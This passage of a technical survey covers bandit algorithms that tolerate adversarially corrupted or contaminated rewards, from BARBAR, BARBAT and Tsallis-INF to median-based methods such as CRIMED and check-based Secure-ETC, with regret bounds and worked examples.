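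1. It plans λ/g² plays for each arm, where g is the arm's estimated gap from the previous epoch and λ is 1,024·ln(8K·log₂T/δ). The epoch lasts for the sum of these planned plays, N.
2. In each of the N rounds it draws an arm at random, with probability proportional to the planned plays.
3. It divides each arm's total observed reward in this epoch by the arm's planned plays. It ignores the rewards from all earlier epochs.
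4. It lowers each of these averages by one-sixteenth of the arm's previous estimated gap and takes the highest result as its benchmark. An arm's new estimated gap is the difference between this benchmark and the arm's own average, or 2^(−m) if that is larger.

The minimum of 2^(−m) halves in each epoch, so the arm that looks best gets four times as many plays as in the previous epoch. If the estimates are accurate and the minimum has reached 1/32, arm A gets about 1,000λ plays in the next epoch and arm B about 100λ. One epoch later, arm A gets about 4,000λ and arm B still gets about 100λ. Arm B therefore adds about λ/Δ to the loss in each epoch. There are at most log₂ T epochs and λ contains a logarithm, so the total loss is of order log² T/Δ.

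An arm with a bad record still gets some plays in every epoch. If an attacker makes arm A look worthless for a whole epoch, arm A's estimated gap rises to at most about 1, and the learner still plans about λ plays for it in the next epoch. Those plays alone determine arm A's next estimate, because the learner ignores older data. Active arm elimination, by contrast, would have dropped arm A permanently.

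Against a weak attacker, drawing arms at random makes the average of a rarely played arm about as hard to move as that of a frequently played one. Suppose the learner plays an arm with probability q in each of the N rounds of an epoch, and the attacker plans C units of corruption for that arm. The learner plays the arm about qN times and receives about qC units of corruption, so the arm's average moves by about C/N regardless of q. For example, an arm with a 1% chance of being played gets about 100 plays in 10,000 rounds. To move its average by 0.05, the attacker must plan 500 units of corruption, although only about 5 of them reach the learner.

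The loss from an attack is therefore proportional to the corruption used. To hide a gap of Δ, the attacker must move an average by an amount of order Δ, which takes corruption of order ΔN. In the next epoch the learner plays the inferior arm at most about 4N times, losing up to 4ΔN. Later epochs add little loss because old estimates affect new ones only through the margin of one-sixteenth. In the proof, the effect of an error shrinks eightfold per epoch while the number of plays grows fourfold.

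However, by lowering the best arm's rewards, an attacker can make all the inferior arms look good at once. This multiplies the loss by K. Gupta and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is of order

KC + Σ (log T/Δ(a))·log(K log T/δ)

Because the gaps no longer affect the C term in the bound, the learner can tolerate much more corruption when the gaps are small. On the hardest instances, where every gap is √(K/T), corruption up to order √(T/K) leaves the bound essentially unchanged. For two arms and 100,000 rounds, this is about 220 units of corruption, ignoring constants and logarithms.

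But those constants are large. With a failure probability of 1%, λ is about 10,400. BARBAR would then spend all 100,000 rounds in its first two epochs, playing arms A and B equally often, and its regret would be 5,000 even with no corruption. The theorem describes how regret grows over very long runs, and a shorter run would need a much smaller λ.

### Removing the factor K

Gupta and colleagues gave an example in which BARBAR loses an amount of order KC. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. After many epochs, the learner plays the good arm almost all the time, so that arm's planned plays make up nearly the whole epoch. The attacker uses its whole corruption budget on one such epoch, reporting 0 whenever the learner plays the good arm. All the arms then look equally good, so the learner plans the maximum number of plays for each. The next epoch is about K times as long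 as it would have been, and the learner plays each of the K − 1 bad arms on the order of C times.

They suspected that a better algorithm could avoid the factor K, because they could remove it when the learner had certain extra information. A learner that knows C can make every epoch long enough to dilute the corruption, giving the extra rounds to the arm that looks best. A learner that knows all the corruption comes at the start can restart active arm elimination each time the number of rounds doubles. Knowing the smallest gap or the mean of the best arm is also enough.

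*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removed the factor without any such information. Its algorithm, BARBAT ("Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust"), fixes the length of epoch m in advance at about Kλ·4^(m−1) rounds, where λ now grows slowly with m. Each arm still gets λ/g² planned plays, except the one with the highest average in the previous epoch, which gets all the remaining rounds.

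An attacker can no longer lengthen an epoch, and needs about K times as much corruption to spoil one because the epochs are K times as long from the start. An inferior arm that is not in the lead gets at most about 4N/K plays in the next epoch, so the total loss from all K arms is of order ΔN, the same order as the corruption used.

Giving so many rounds to the leading arm is risky, because that arm may be inferior. But to put an arm with gap Δ in the lead, an attacker needs corruption of order ΔN, and playing that arm for the whole next epoch costs only a few times as much. Noise can also produce a wrong leader, so Hu and Chen make the allowed chance of error smaller in each successive epoch. The expected regret is of order

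C + Σ log T·log(KT)/Δ(a) + K·log(1/Δ)·log(K/Δ)/Δ

where Δ without an arm is the smallest positive gap. The last term does not grow with T. BARBAT does not need to know T either, and it comes within a constant factor of the unavoidable loss from corruption. The remaining weakness is log² T where log T should be possible. Its constants are also too large for the running example, in which it too would play both arms equally for all 100,000 rounds.

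### Follow-the-regularized-leader

Follow-the-regularized-leader is another family of algorithms. In every round, the learner computes a new probability for each arm from that arm's total loss so far, where a loss is 1 minus a reward. There are no epochs, and no arm is eliminated. To keep the learner from settling on one arm too early, the algorithms include a regularizer, a term that favours spreading the probability over several arms.

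Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, used a regularizer made of the square roots of the probabilities. In round t, arm a then has probability

w(a) = 4/[η·(L(a) − x)]²

Here L(a) is the arm's estimated total loss, η = 2/√t is the learning rate, and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After playing an arm, the learner divides the observed loss by the probability of having played it and adds the result to L(a). The other totals stay the same. On average, the estimate for every arm equals the correct total.

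Without corruption, an arm with gap Δ falls behind the best arm by about Δt after t rounds, so the learner plays it with probability about 1/(Δ²t). For arm B, this is just under 1% at round 10,000 and about 0.1% at round 100,000. Over T rounds, this adds up to about (log T)/Δ² plays, which is the right amount of exploration, although the learner never estimates a gap. Zimmert and Seldin's theorem has small constants. For arms A and B, it limits the regret to about 650 on clean rewards, or about 1,790, counted on the corrupted rewards, if an attacker chooses every reward.

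The same argument covers everything in between. Let S be the expected number of times the learner plays arm B. Whatever a weak attacker does, regret on the corrupted rewards is at most of order √(S·log T). It is also at least ΔS − 2C, because each play of arm B loses Δ in true reward and corruption can offset at most 2C of the total. Both can hold only if S is at most of order log T/Δ² + C/Δ. Putting this value of S into the two ways of counting gives

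Regret on corrupted rewards: log T/Δ + √(C·log T/Δ)

Regret on true rewards: ΔS, which is of order log T/Δ + C

The learner makes the same mistakes under both definitions of regret, but they add less regret when it is measured on the corrupted rewards. When regret is measured on the true rewards, the bounds for Tsallis-INF and BARBAT have the same corruption term, and the other term is smaller for Tsallis-INF by only a logarithmic factor.

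The worst attack also depends on whether the learner's loss is measured on true or corrupted rewards. If an attacker with a budget of 1,000 hides the gap between arms A and B for 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at least 500 in true reward. It loses nothing on corrupted rewards, because both arms appear to give the same reward during those rounds. Ito showed that the attacker can increase the loss on corrupted rewards by leaving a small gap of about √(ΔK/C), here 0.014. The learner still cannot reliably tell the arms apart in 10,000 rounds. If it plays arm B half the time, it loses about 70 on corrupted rewards and 500 on true ones. Ito used this construction to prove that a √C term is unavoidable in the loss on corrupted rewards.

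The loss of order C also remains when the learner sees the reward of every option in each round, as in prediction with expert advice. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) found that the best possible regret for N options is of order (log N)/Δ + C, and that a simple algorithm achieves it without knowing C.

The √C bounds apply to expected regret, where gains in some runs can offset losses in others. Lykouris and colleagues proved a stricter limit for the regret of a single run, even on corrupted rewards. If a learner's regret on clean rewards is of order log T/Δ, it loses an amount of order C with constant probability on some corrupted instances.

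Zimmert and Seldin's proof requires a unique best arm. They suspected that the algorithm itself doesn't need one, and Ito later removed this condition from the proof. Hu and Chen prefer elimination because follow-the-regularized-leader must solve a small optimization problem in every round and is hard to use when rewards arrive in batches or several learners share the work. BARBAT can divide each epoch among V cooperating learners, so that each has about 1/V of the regret.

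### What strong attackers change

The layers, BARBAR, BARBAT and Tsallis-INF all depend on the attacker not knowing which arm the learner will draw, so they give no such protection against a strong attacker. For the arm with a 1% chance of being played, a strong attacker needs only 5 units of corruption to move the average by 0.05, while a weak attacker needs 500. The layers fail in a similar way because, once the fast layers have dropped arm A, only slower layers play it, and the attacker can corrupt exactly those plays.

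Widening the intervals by C/n still works, because C units of corruption can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n, no matter when the attacker applies them. Wang and colleagues' bound of Σ log T/Δ(a) + KC holds for strong attackers, and the KC term matches their lower bound.

A learner that does not know C does far worse, because a budget about as large as its regret on clean rewards can force regret proportional to T. Suppose a learner guarantees regret of order √T + C^β. A budget of order √T can force regret of order T, so (√T)^β must be at least of order T, which requires β ≥ 2. In general, Wang and colleagues showed that a bound of the form T^α + C^β, with α between 1/2 and 1, requires β ≥ 1/α, so a guarantee of lower regret without an attack comes with a higher penalty under attack.

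Their algorithm for unknown C achieves regret of √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. It eliminates arms in phases, each twice as long as the last and assuming half as much corruption. Early phases are short, so they need very wide confidence intervals. Later phases average over more plays, so the learner can risk assuming less corruption. Once the assumed corruption falls below C, an attacker may cause the algorithm to drop the best arm, but by then each arm gets on the order of T/C plays per phase. With two arms, C units of corruption can then move an average by only about C²/T, so the surviving arm is nearly as good as the best one. Over T rounds, the difference adds up to about C².

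Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues had already used phases of this kind against strong attackers in linear bandits. According to Wang and colleagues, that earlier bound becomes K√(KT) + K²C² when applied to K separate arms. Their own analysis reduces both terms by a factor of K.

For arms A and B, KC² passes 10,000, the largest possible loss, when C is about 70. A learner given the budget of 70 would have a corruption term of only 140, again ignoring constants.

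For larger budgets, Wang and colleagues also considered running about log₂ T copies of an algorithm that must be told C. The copies assume budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a second algorithm learns which copy to follow. Depending on the second algorithm, the regret is of order KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3). The T^(2/3) bound is lower than the C² bound once C exceeds about T^(4/9), but no version is best for every C, so a learner that does not know C has no clear way to choose.

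Knowing the corruption budget also matters when the rewards follow no fixed distribution even before the attack. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) studied this setting in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, with attackers that corrupt the chosen arm's reward. They gave an algorithm with tight regret for a known budget, and showed that learners that don't know it can have regret proportional to T even when the budget grows more slowly than T.

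### Linear and generalized linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of d numbers, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all arms, so playing one arm also gives information about others. A generalized linear bandit passes this sum through a fixed function, for example to convert it into the probability of a click.

Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, assume a strong attacker and a known C. Their algorithm gives less weight to a reward when the learner has little data on similar arms, since a single false reward does the most harm there. Corruption adds regret of order dκC, where κ is large if the curve is nearly flat somewhere. They also prove that regret of order dC is unavoidable. The regret from corruption depends on the number of dimensions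 d instead of the number of arms K, which is a great improvement when there are thousands of arms and only a few dimensions.

Earlier versions of follow-the-regularized-leader for linear bandits typically had regret without corruption that grew in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, designed a version for a finite number of arms whose regret without corruption is of order c*·log K·log T. Here c* measures the lowest regret at which a learner can gather enough information to identify the best arm. It can be small even when the smallest gap is tiny, because in some problems a few pulls of a third arm reveal which of two close arms is better. Zhao and Tan found that such problems are not easier under corruption, because an attacker needs little corruption to close a small gap, even one that is easy to measure.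 Corruption adds a term of order √C to their algorithm's regret, and they constructed instances with constant c* on which every learner loses at least order √(C/Δ), up to a ceiling of √T. With infinitely many arms, even the √C form can fail.

### The bounds compared

The table leaves out constant factors and terms that do not grow with T or C. Sums run over the inferior arms.

| Method | Attacker | Knows C? | Regret counted on | Order of regret |
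|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals | Weak or strong | Yes | True rewards | Σ log T/Δ(a) + KC |
| Layered elimination | Weak | No | Either | Σ (KC + log T)·log(KT)/Δ(a) |
| BARBAR | Weak | No | True rewards | Σ log²(KT)/Δ(a) + KC |
| BARBAT | Weak | No | True rewards | Σ log T·log(KT)/Δ(a) + C |
| Tsallis-INF | Weak | No | Corrupted rewards | Σ log T/Δ(a) + √(C·Σ log T/Δ(a)) |
| Tsallis-INF | Weak | No | True rewards | Σ log T/Δ(a) + C |
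| Phased elimination | Strong | No | True rewards | √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms |
| Choosing among copies | Strong | No | True rewards | KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3), up to logarithms |
| Weighted generalized linear bandit | Strong | Yes | True rewards | d√T + dκC, up to logarithms |

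## How well can robust averages do when a fixed share of rewards is corrupted?

When a fixed share of rewards is corrupted, the total corruption C grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so bounds that depend on C guarantee very little. A learner can still limit the effect of the corruption by replacing ordinary averages with robust ones, such as the median. Some error remains that more data does not reduce, so the learner cannot reliably find the best arm if another arm's mean reward is too close to it.

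The standard model is Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. When the learner plays an arm with true reward distribution P, it sees a draw from P with probability 1 − ε and a draw from another distribution Q with probability ε. The observed reward has the distribution

(1 − ε)·P + ε·Q

Q can be any distribution and can vary across arms and rounds. The learner does not know which observations came from Q.

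The mean of the observed rewards is (1 − ε)μ + εq, where μ is the true mean and q is the mean of Q. If rewards have no upper limit, q has none either, so even a small ε can move the observed mean to any value. Bounding the rewards helps only if the range is narrow. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) gives the example of a survey to find the best-paid academic department, in which some people misread the question or convert currencies wrongly. If salaries run from zero to a million dollars, contaminating 10% of the answers can move a department's mean by roughly 100,000 dollars, which may be more than the difference between departments.

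### The median and the trimmed mean

The median depends on how many false values lie on each side of it, but not on how extreme they are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 observations are false and all of them are higher than every real one. The median is then about the 500th lowest of the 900 real values, or their 56th percentile. If the false values are all lower than every real one, the median is at the 44th percentile instead. In general, if a share ε of the observations is false, the median can move up to the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile of the true distribution or down to the 1 − 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile. For a Gaussian distribution and ε = 10%, this is a shift of at most 0.14 standard deviations.

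A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest observations and averages the rest. Niss and Tewari used one in crUCB, a 2020 version of UCB that *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes. crUCB removes the αn lowest and αn highest of each arm's n rewards, rounding αn up. After an arm's first play, this leaves nothing to average, so the estimate defaults to zero and the arm gets a very low score. The 2025 paper modifies crUCB to avoid this.

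A related method clips extreme values instead of dropping them. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) gives the steps:

1. Split the M observations into two halves.
2. Sort the first half and take its ζ and 1 − ζ quantiles as cutoffs, where ζ = 8ε + 24·log(4/δ)/M and δ is the allowed chance of failure.
3. In the second half, raise every value below the lower cutoff to that cutoff, and lower every value above the upper cutoff in the same way.
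4. Average the second half.

With 10,000 observations, ε = 1% and δ = 1%, the cutoffs are at about the 9th and 91st percentiles. The method requires ζ to be below 1/2, so it cannot handle contamination above about 6%. For the median, the limit is 50%. Recent work uses estimators of this kind in reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), for example, applies one when both the rewards and the observed states may be corrupted.

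Neither the median nor trimming helps much with rewards of 0 and 1, because a false 1 looks the same as a real one. Their median is 0 or 1 (apart from ties), so two headlines with click rates of 2% and 4% would both have a median of 0. Even on clean data, trimming a tenth of the rewards from each end would change arm A's mean from 0.6 to 0.625. The ordinary mean is a reasonable choice here, since contamination can move it by at most ε.

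### Noise that shrinks and bias that stays

The error of a robust average has two parts. For Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1, Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give a bound on the error of the median that holds with 95% probability when ε is small and n is large:

|median − μ| ≤ 2.57·(1.36/√n + ε)

The first term comes from noise and shrinks as the number of rewards, n, grows. The second is a bias that does not depend on n. At ε = 1% the two are equal after about 18,500 rewards, and collecting a hundred times as many would reduce the total error by only 45%. No other estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than 1/√n + ε.

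The bias can be larger if the rewards are not Gaussian. When the learner knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, the clipped mean in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) has a bias of order σ√ε. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) proves that an error of this order is unavoidable. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0, and another gives 3.16 in a tenth of rounds and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 0.316. If contamination changes a tenth of the first arm's rewards to 3.16, the two arms look identical, so the learner cannot tell whether rare large rewards are false or make up most of an arm's true mean.

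A bandit algorithm can use a robust average in place of the mean and add the largest possible bias to the width of its confidence intervals. An elimination algorithm with these wider intervals is unlikely to drop the best arm, but it may never separate arms with similar mean rewards. In UCB, adding the same bias allowance to every arm doesn't change which arm is chosen, because it raises all the scores equally.

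### Gaps that no learner can resolve

The remaining bias is not a weakness of particular estimators. Two different clean distributions can produce exactly the same contaminated data if they are close enough, and no method can then tell them apart. Closeness here means total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The condition is

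TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε/(1 − ε)

To see why, let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of the two distributions, or their probabilities if the rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose contamination turns both into the same distribution, with density m. The clean rewards still make up a share 1 − ε of the data, so m is at least (1 − ε)p₁ and at least (1 − ε)p₂ everywhere. It is therefore at least (1 − ε) times the larger of the two. The larger of the two densities has a total of 1 + TV, and m has a total of 1, so

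1 ≥ (1 − ε)(1 + TV)

which rearranges to the condition above.

The argument also works in reverse. If the condition holds, (1 − ε) times the larger density at each point has a total of at most 1. Adding any missing probability, anywhere, gives a distribution m. Both (m − (1 − ε)p₁)/ε and (m − (1 − ε)p₂)/ε are never negative and have a total of 1, so they are valid contaminating distributions. Contaminating p₁ with the first and p₂ with the second produces m in both cases.

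For rewards of 0 and 1, TV is the difference between the two means. The means of arms A and B differ by 0.1, so contamination can hide which arm has the higher mean when ε/(1 − ε) is at least 0.1, or equivalently when ε is at least 1/11 (about 9.1%).

Suppose ε = 10%, all of arm A's contaminated rewards are 0, and all of arm B's are 1. Arm A's observed mean is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and arm B's is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, so arm B looks better. The same observed means could arise if arm B's true mean were 0.6 and arm A's were 0.5. Any learner therefore loses at least 5,000 in one of the two cases, as with the mirrored pair of worlds.

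At ε = 5%, arm A's observed mean cannot fall below 0.57 and arm B's cannot rise above 0.525. Arm A always looks better, but the observed gap may shrink from 0.1 to 0.045. Explore-then-commit would then need about 12,700 samples of each arm instead of 2,600, and its regret would rise from 260 to about 1,270.

Even then, the learner cannot be certain that arm A is better, because observed means of 0.57 and 0.525 are also consistent with arm B being better by about 0.005. If the learner knows that the gap is at least 0.1, it can rule this out. If it doesn't know this, choosing arm A when arm B is better would lower its average reward by only about 0.005.

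The table shows the largest gap that contamination can hide. For Gaussian arms with the same standard deviation, this gap is 2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the standard Gaussian quantile function. The gap is twice the largest shift in one arm's median because contamination can lower the better arm's median and raise the other's.

| Contamination rate ε | Rewards of 0 and 1 | Gaussian rewards, in standard deviations |
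|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.333 | 0.86 |
| 40% | 0.667 | 1.93 |

### Finding the arm with the highest median

Altschuler, Brunel and Malek studied how to identify the best arm with high probability, using as few samples as possible. They defined the best arm as the one with the highest true median, because arbitrary contamination makes the mean impossible to estimate without further assumptions. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) later studied the same problem using means instead of medians.

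The analysis covers three adversaries. An oblivious adversary chooses the contaminating distributions in advance. A prescient adversary chooses the false values knowing every true reward, past and future, and which observations will be contaminated. A malicious adversary can also make contamination more likely when the true reward has a particular value, as long as each observation is contaminated with probability ε overall.

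The prescient adversary is no more harmful than the oblivious one. Either one moves a median as far as it can by making every false value extreme, which does not require knowing the true rewards. A malicious adversary can do more, because it can choose to replace only rewards on one side of the median. At ε = 10%, it can push the median to the 60th percentile instead of the 56th, which for Gaussian rewards is a shift of 0.25 standard deviations instead of 0.14. With arms A and B, it could turn only ones into zeros for arm A and only zeros into ones for arm B, so a rate of 5% would be enough to give both arms an observed mean of 0.55.

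The difficulty of the problem depends on the effective gap, which is the true gap minus the largest possible bias for each of the two arms:

Effective gap = Δ − U(best arm) − U(other arm)

If the effective gap is zero or negative, contamination can make the two medians equal, and no algorithm can succeed in general. If it is positive for every inferior arm, the learner needs on the order of 1/(effective gap)² samples for each of them, times a logarithmic factor. Altschuler and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches this up to a small logarithmic factor. For two Gaussian arms half a standard deviation apart, 10% contamination reduces the effective gap to about 0.22, so the learner needs about five times as many samples.

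Their algorithm adapts successive elimination, which works like active arm elimination. It starts with a larger batch of samples from each arm because their guarantee for the median requires a minimum sample size. It then drops any arm whose median is below the highest median by more than twice the allowance for noise. It needs no extra allowance for bias because, if the effective gaps are positive, bias alone cannot put an inferior arm ahead.

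Some faster algorithms are harder to adapt to contamination. On clean data, they can safely drop the best arm if one almost as good remains, because the small losses from successive rounds add up to a small total. Under contamination, each new comparison adds bias, so a series of apparently small losses can leave the algorithm with a much worse arm.

### Regret under contamination

Contaminated rewards can be arbitrarily large, which is a problem for regret only if it counts the observed rewards. Because of these large rewards, Altschuler and colleagues thought that regret was not a sensible goal in this setting. *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) and later work define regret by the true rewards instead. Kapoor and colleagues developed algorithms that resist sparse corruption for ordinary bandits and for contextual ones, in which the learner sees information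 about each round before choosing.

In *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, Mathieu, Basu and Maillard (2022) allowed unbounded contamination and true rewards that are sometimes extreme. Their algorithm, HuberUCB, replaces the mean in UCB with Huber's estimator, which treats observations near the centre as the mean does but limits the influence of distant ones. They proved a lower bound on regret and showed that HuberUCB's regret comes close to it. They also gave a faster version that updates the estimate as rewards arrive.

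Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, matched the lower bound exactly over long runs for Gaussian arms with known variance. Their lower bound applies to any algorithm that plays inferior arms rarely in every problem of a given class, whatever the contamination. Under the worst contamination, such an algorithm must play each inferior arm at least about

log T / KL_ε

times. KL divergence measures how quickly data from one distribution can rule out another. KL_ε is its smallest value when an adversary may contaminate both the inferior arm's distribution and one with a mean as high as the best arm's. If contamination can make the two identical, KL_ε is zero and logarithmic regret is impossible. For Gaussian arms, this happens at exactly the gaps in the table above.

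Contamination makes even large gaps harder to detect. For two Gaussian arms one standard deviation apart, the divergence is 0.5 on clean data and about 0.14 with 10% contamination. Under the long-run formula, the minimum number of plays over 100,000 rounds therefore rises from about 23 to 82. The divergence has no upper limit on clean data, but at this contamination rate KL_ε cannot exceed about 1.76, however large the gap.

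The algorithm, also called CRIMED, first plays each arm a fixed number of times and computes the median of its observed rewards. It then gives each arm a score and plays the arm with the lowest one:

Score = n·KL_ε(gap) + log n

Here n is the number of times the learner has played the arm. The gap is the difference between the highest median and this arm's median, plus the largest amount by which contamination could have narrowed that difference. For the arm with the highest median, the score is log n. An inferior arm's score stays below that arm's score until the learner has played the inferior arm about log T/KL_ε times, which is the number in the lower bound.

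Agrawal and colleagues tested CRIMED on three Gaussian arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a contamination rate of 1%. In one test, the false rewards were centred on 10 for the two inferior arms and −20 for the best arm, which gave the best arm the lowest observed mean. Over 10,000 rounds and 100 repetitions, regret grew linearly with the number of rounds for an algorithm of the same type that used ordinary means, but only logarithmically for CRIMED and the earlier robust UCB algorithm. CRIMED had lower regret than robust UCB, and CRIMED performed about as well when the false rewards had no finite mean.

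The false rewards in these tests were easy to distinguish from real ones, and the smallest gap was about eight times the largest gap that 1% contamination could hide. The theory also relies on Gaussian rewards. If the distribution is asymmetric, its median may be far from its mean, and picking the arm with the highest median may be wrong even on clean data. But CRIMED can handle any contamination rate below 50%, while the earlier algorithms of Kapoor, Mathieu and their co-authors allow only much lower rates. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) still cites HuberUCB and CRIMED as the recent work on unbounded contamination.

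### When the contamination rate is unknown

A learner can compute a median without knowing ε, but it needs a limit on ε to judge how accurate the median is. Agrawal and colleagues proved that logarithmic regret is impossible without a known limit below 50%. At 50%, an adversary can replace half of each arm's rewards with draws from the other arm's distribution, which makes the two arms look identical.

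Even with such a limit, not knowing the exact rate can make confidence intervals much wider. Luo and Gao considered Gaussian rewards when the learner knows only that ε is at most 5%. The shortest possible confidence interval has a length of order 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)), compared with 1/√n + ε when the rate is known. With a million clean rewards, and ignoring constants, the length is about 0.27 instead of 0.001, because the learner cannot rule out contamination. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) found a smaller but still substantial increase in length against a weaker adversary, which can shift the means of some observations but cannot control their noise.

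For rewards of 0 and 1, the interval may not shrink at all. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives the example of data with 10% ones. These could be clean rewards from an arm with a mean of 0.1, or rewards with 10% contamination from an arm whose true rewards are always 0. If the learner cannot rule out either contamination rate, its interval must include both 0 and 0.1, however much data it has. The exception is when the true mean is very close to 0 or 1. If every observed reward is 0, the true mean must be close to 0, because contamination below 50% could not have hidden many ones.

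How much accuracy is lost also depends on what the learner estimates. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, studied regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with other variables. In their setting, contamination affects only the noise. They constructed intervals that do not require knowing ε, yet are of the same order as the best intervals when ε is known. Choosing between arms can be easier for a similar reason. Altschuler and colleagues note that if every arm has the same contaminating distribution, the medians stay in the same order, apart from possible ties. The means of arms A and B would also stay in order. At 10% contamination, their observed gap would be 0.09 in arm A's favor, whatever that shared distribution was.

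## How many clean rewards restore ordinary regret?

If an attacker can change every reward the learner sees, even a robust average of them gives no information about the arms. Rangi and colleagues worked out how many clean rewards the learner then needs. In their verification model, the learner picks an arm in each round and decides whether to check its reward. If it does not check, a strong attacker can show it any value between 0 and 1, with no limit on the total corruption.

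A learner that checked every round would have the same regret as if there were no attacker, but checks take time or money. Rangi and colleagues proved that, for given gaps, order log T checks are necessary and sufficient to keep regret at order log T.

### Secure-ETC

A false reward does harm only if the learner uses it to choose an arm. Explore-then-commit uses rewards only while it explores, so it needs to check only those. The version with checks, Secure-ETC, works as follows:

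1. The learner explores the arms and checks every reward.
2. It stops when the clean rewards identify the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T.
3. It plays that arm in all remaining rounds, makes no more checks and ignores every reward it sees.

After the learner commits, the attacker can report anything it likes. The learner still collects the arm's true reward, which is what regret counts.

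Rangi and colleagues state the regret of Secure-ETC without a proof, but the proof is short if the learner explores by active arm elimination. The interval around each arm's clean average has half-width

w = √(ln(2KT²)/(2n))

where n is the number of checks of that arm. The learner stops exploring when one arm is left.

By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of n clean rewards misses the true mean by more than w with probability at most 1/(KT²). There are K arms and at most T possible values of n, so all the intervals are correct throughout with probability at least 1 − 1/T. In that case the learner never drops the best arm. The observed difference between the best arm and an arm with gap Δ(a) is at least Δ(a) − 2w, and the learner drops the inferior arm once the difference exceeds 2w. This happens by the time w falls below Δ(a)/4, which takes about

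n(a) = 8·ln(2KT²)/Δ(a)²

checks. Each of these plays loses Δ(a), so exploration adds at most Σ 8·ln(2KT²)/Δ(a) to the regret. If an interval is wrong, the learner may commit to an inferior arm, but it cannot lose more than T in total. Since this has a probability of at most 1/T, it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. The total is of order Σ log T/Δ(a), as it would be without an attacker.

The number of checks equals the number of exploratory plays. Each inferior arm needs n(a) checks, and the learner checks the best arm as often as the last inferior arm it drops. Including the best arm's checks at most doubles the total, so the expected number of checks is of order Σ log T/Δ(a)².

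Neither result depends on the amount of corruption. Secure-ETC's guarantee is the same whether an attacker raises arm B's observed mean to 0.7 for the whole run or nobody attacks.

Because the learner does not know the gaps, it has to fix the error probability in advance and choose the number of checks based on the data.

### What the checks cost for arms A and B

Suppose first that the learner is given the gap of 0.1, so it can set the number of checks in advance. To keep the total probability of error at 1%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,200 checks per arm. Playing arm B 1,200 times loses about 120 in expected reward, while a learner that relied on the corrupted rewards and settled on arm B would lose about 10,000.

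There is also a small chance of committing to the wrong arm. Playing arm B for the remaining 97,600 rounds would lose 9,760, so an error probability of 1% adds at most 98 to the expected regret, for a total of about 218. The regret from this error grows in proportion to T and could reach about 1,000 over a million rounds, while the regret from exploration would still be 120.

Lowering the error to 1/T solves this problem. Over 100,000 rounds, the learner then needs about 2,600 checks per arm and loses about 260 while exploring, but the chance of committing to the wrong arm adds only about 0.1 to the expected loss. Over a million rounds, it needs only 3,000 checks per arm. The 1% error gives a lower total loss over 100,000 rounds, but this advantage disappears in longer runs.

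The learner can make fewer checks if it only needs to get the order of the averages right. The probability of a wrong order is then at most exp(−nΔ²) after n checks per arm. The expected regret is then at most

Δ·n + ΔT·exp(−nΔ²)

The first term is the regret from exploration, and the second is the expected loss from committing to the wrong arm. Their sum is lowest when the error probability is 1/(TΔ²), the level Garivier and colleagues use when the gap is known. This is higher than 1/T because a wrong commitment loses only Δ per round. For arms A and B, this error probability is 0.1%, which takes about 690 checks per arm and gives an expected regret of at most 79.

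A learner that does not know the gap needs more checks. The elimination rule above typically stops after about 4,900 checks per arm, when the half-widths of the two intervals add up to the gap. The proof guarantees only that it stops within about 19,500 checks per arm.

| What the learner knows and requires | Allowed error | Checks per arm | Regret from exploration | Added by a wrong commitment, at most |
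|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known, both averages accurate | 1% | 1,200 | 120 | 98 |
| Gap known, both averages accurate | 1/T | 2,600 | 260 | 0.1 |
| Gap known, correct order only | 1/(TΔ²) = 0.1% | 690 | 69 | 10 |
| Gap unknown, elimination | 1/T | about 4,900 | about 490 | 0.1 |

Better stopping rules can reduce these numbers. For two Gaussian arms with a known gap, Garivier and colleagues compared a fixed number of samples with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. When the allowed error is small, the sequential test needs about a quarter as many samples on average. In Secure-ETC every exploratory sample is a check, so the number of checks would fall by the same proportion.

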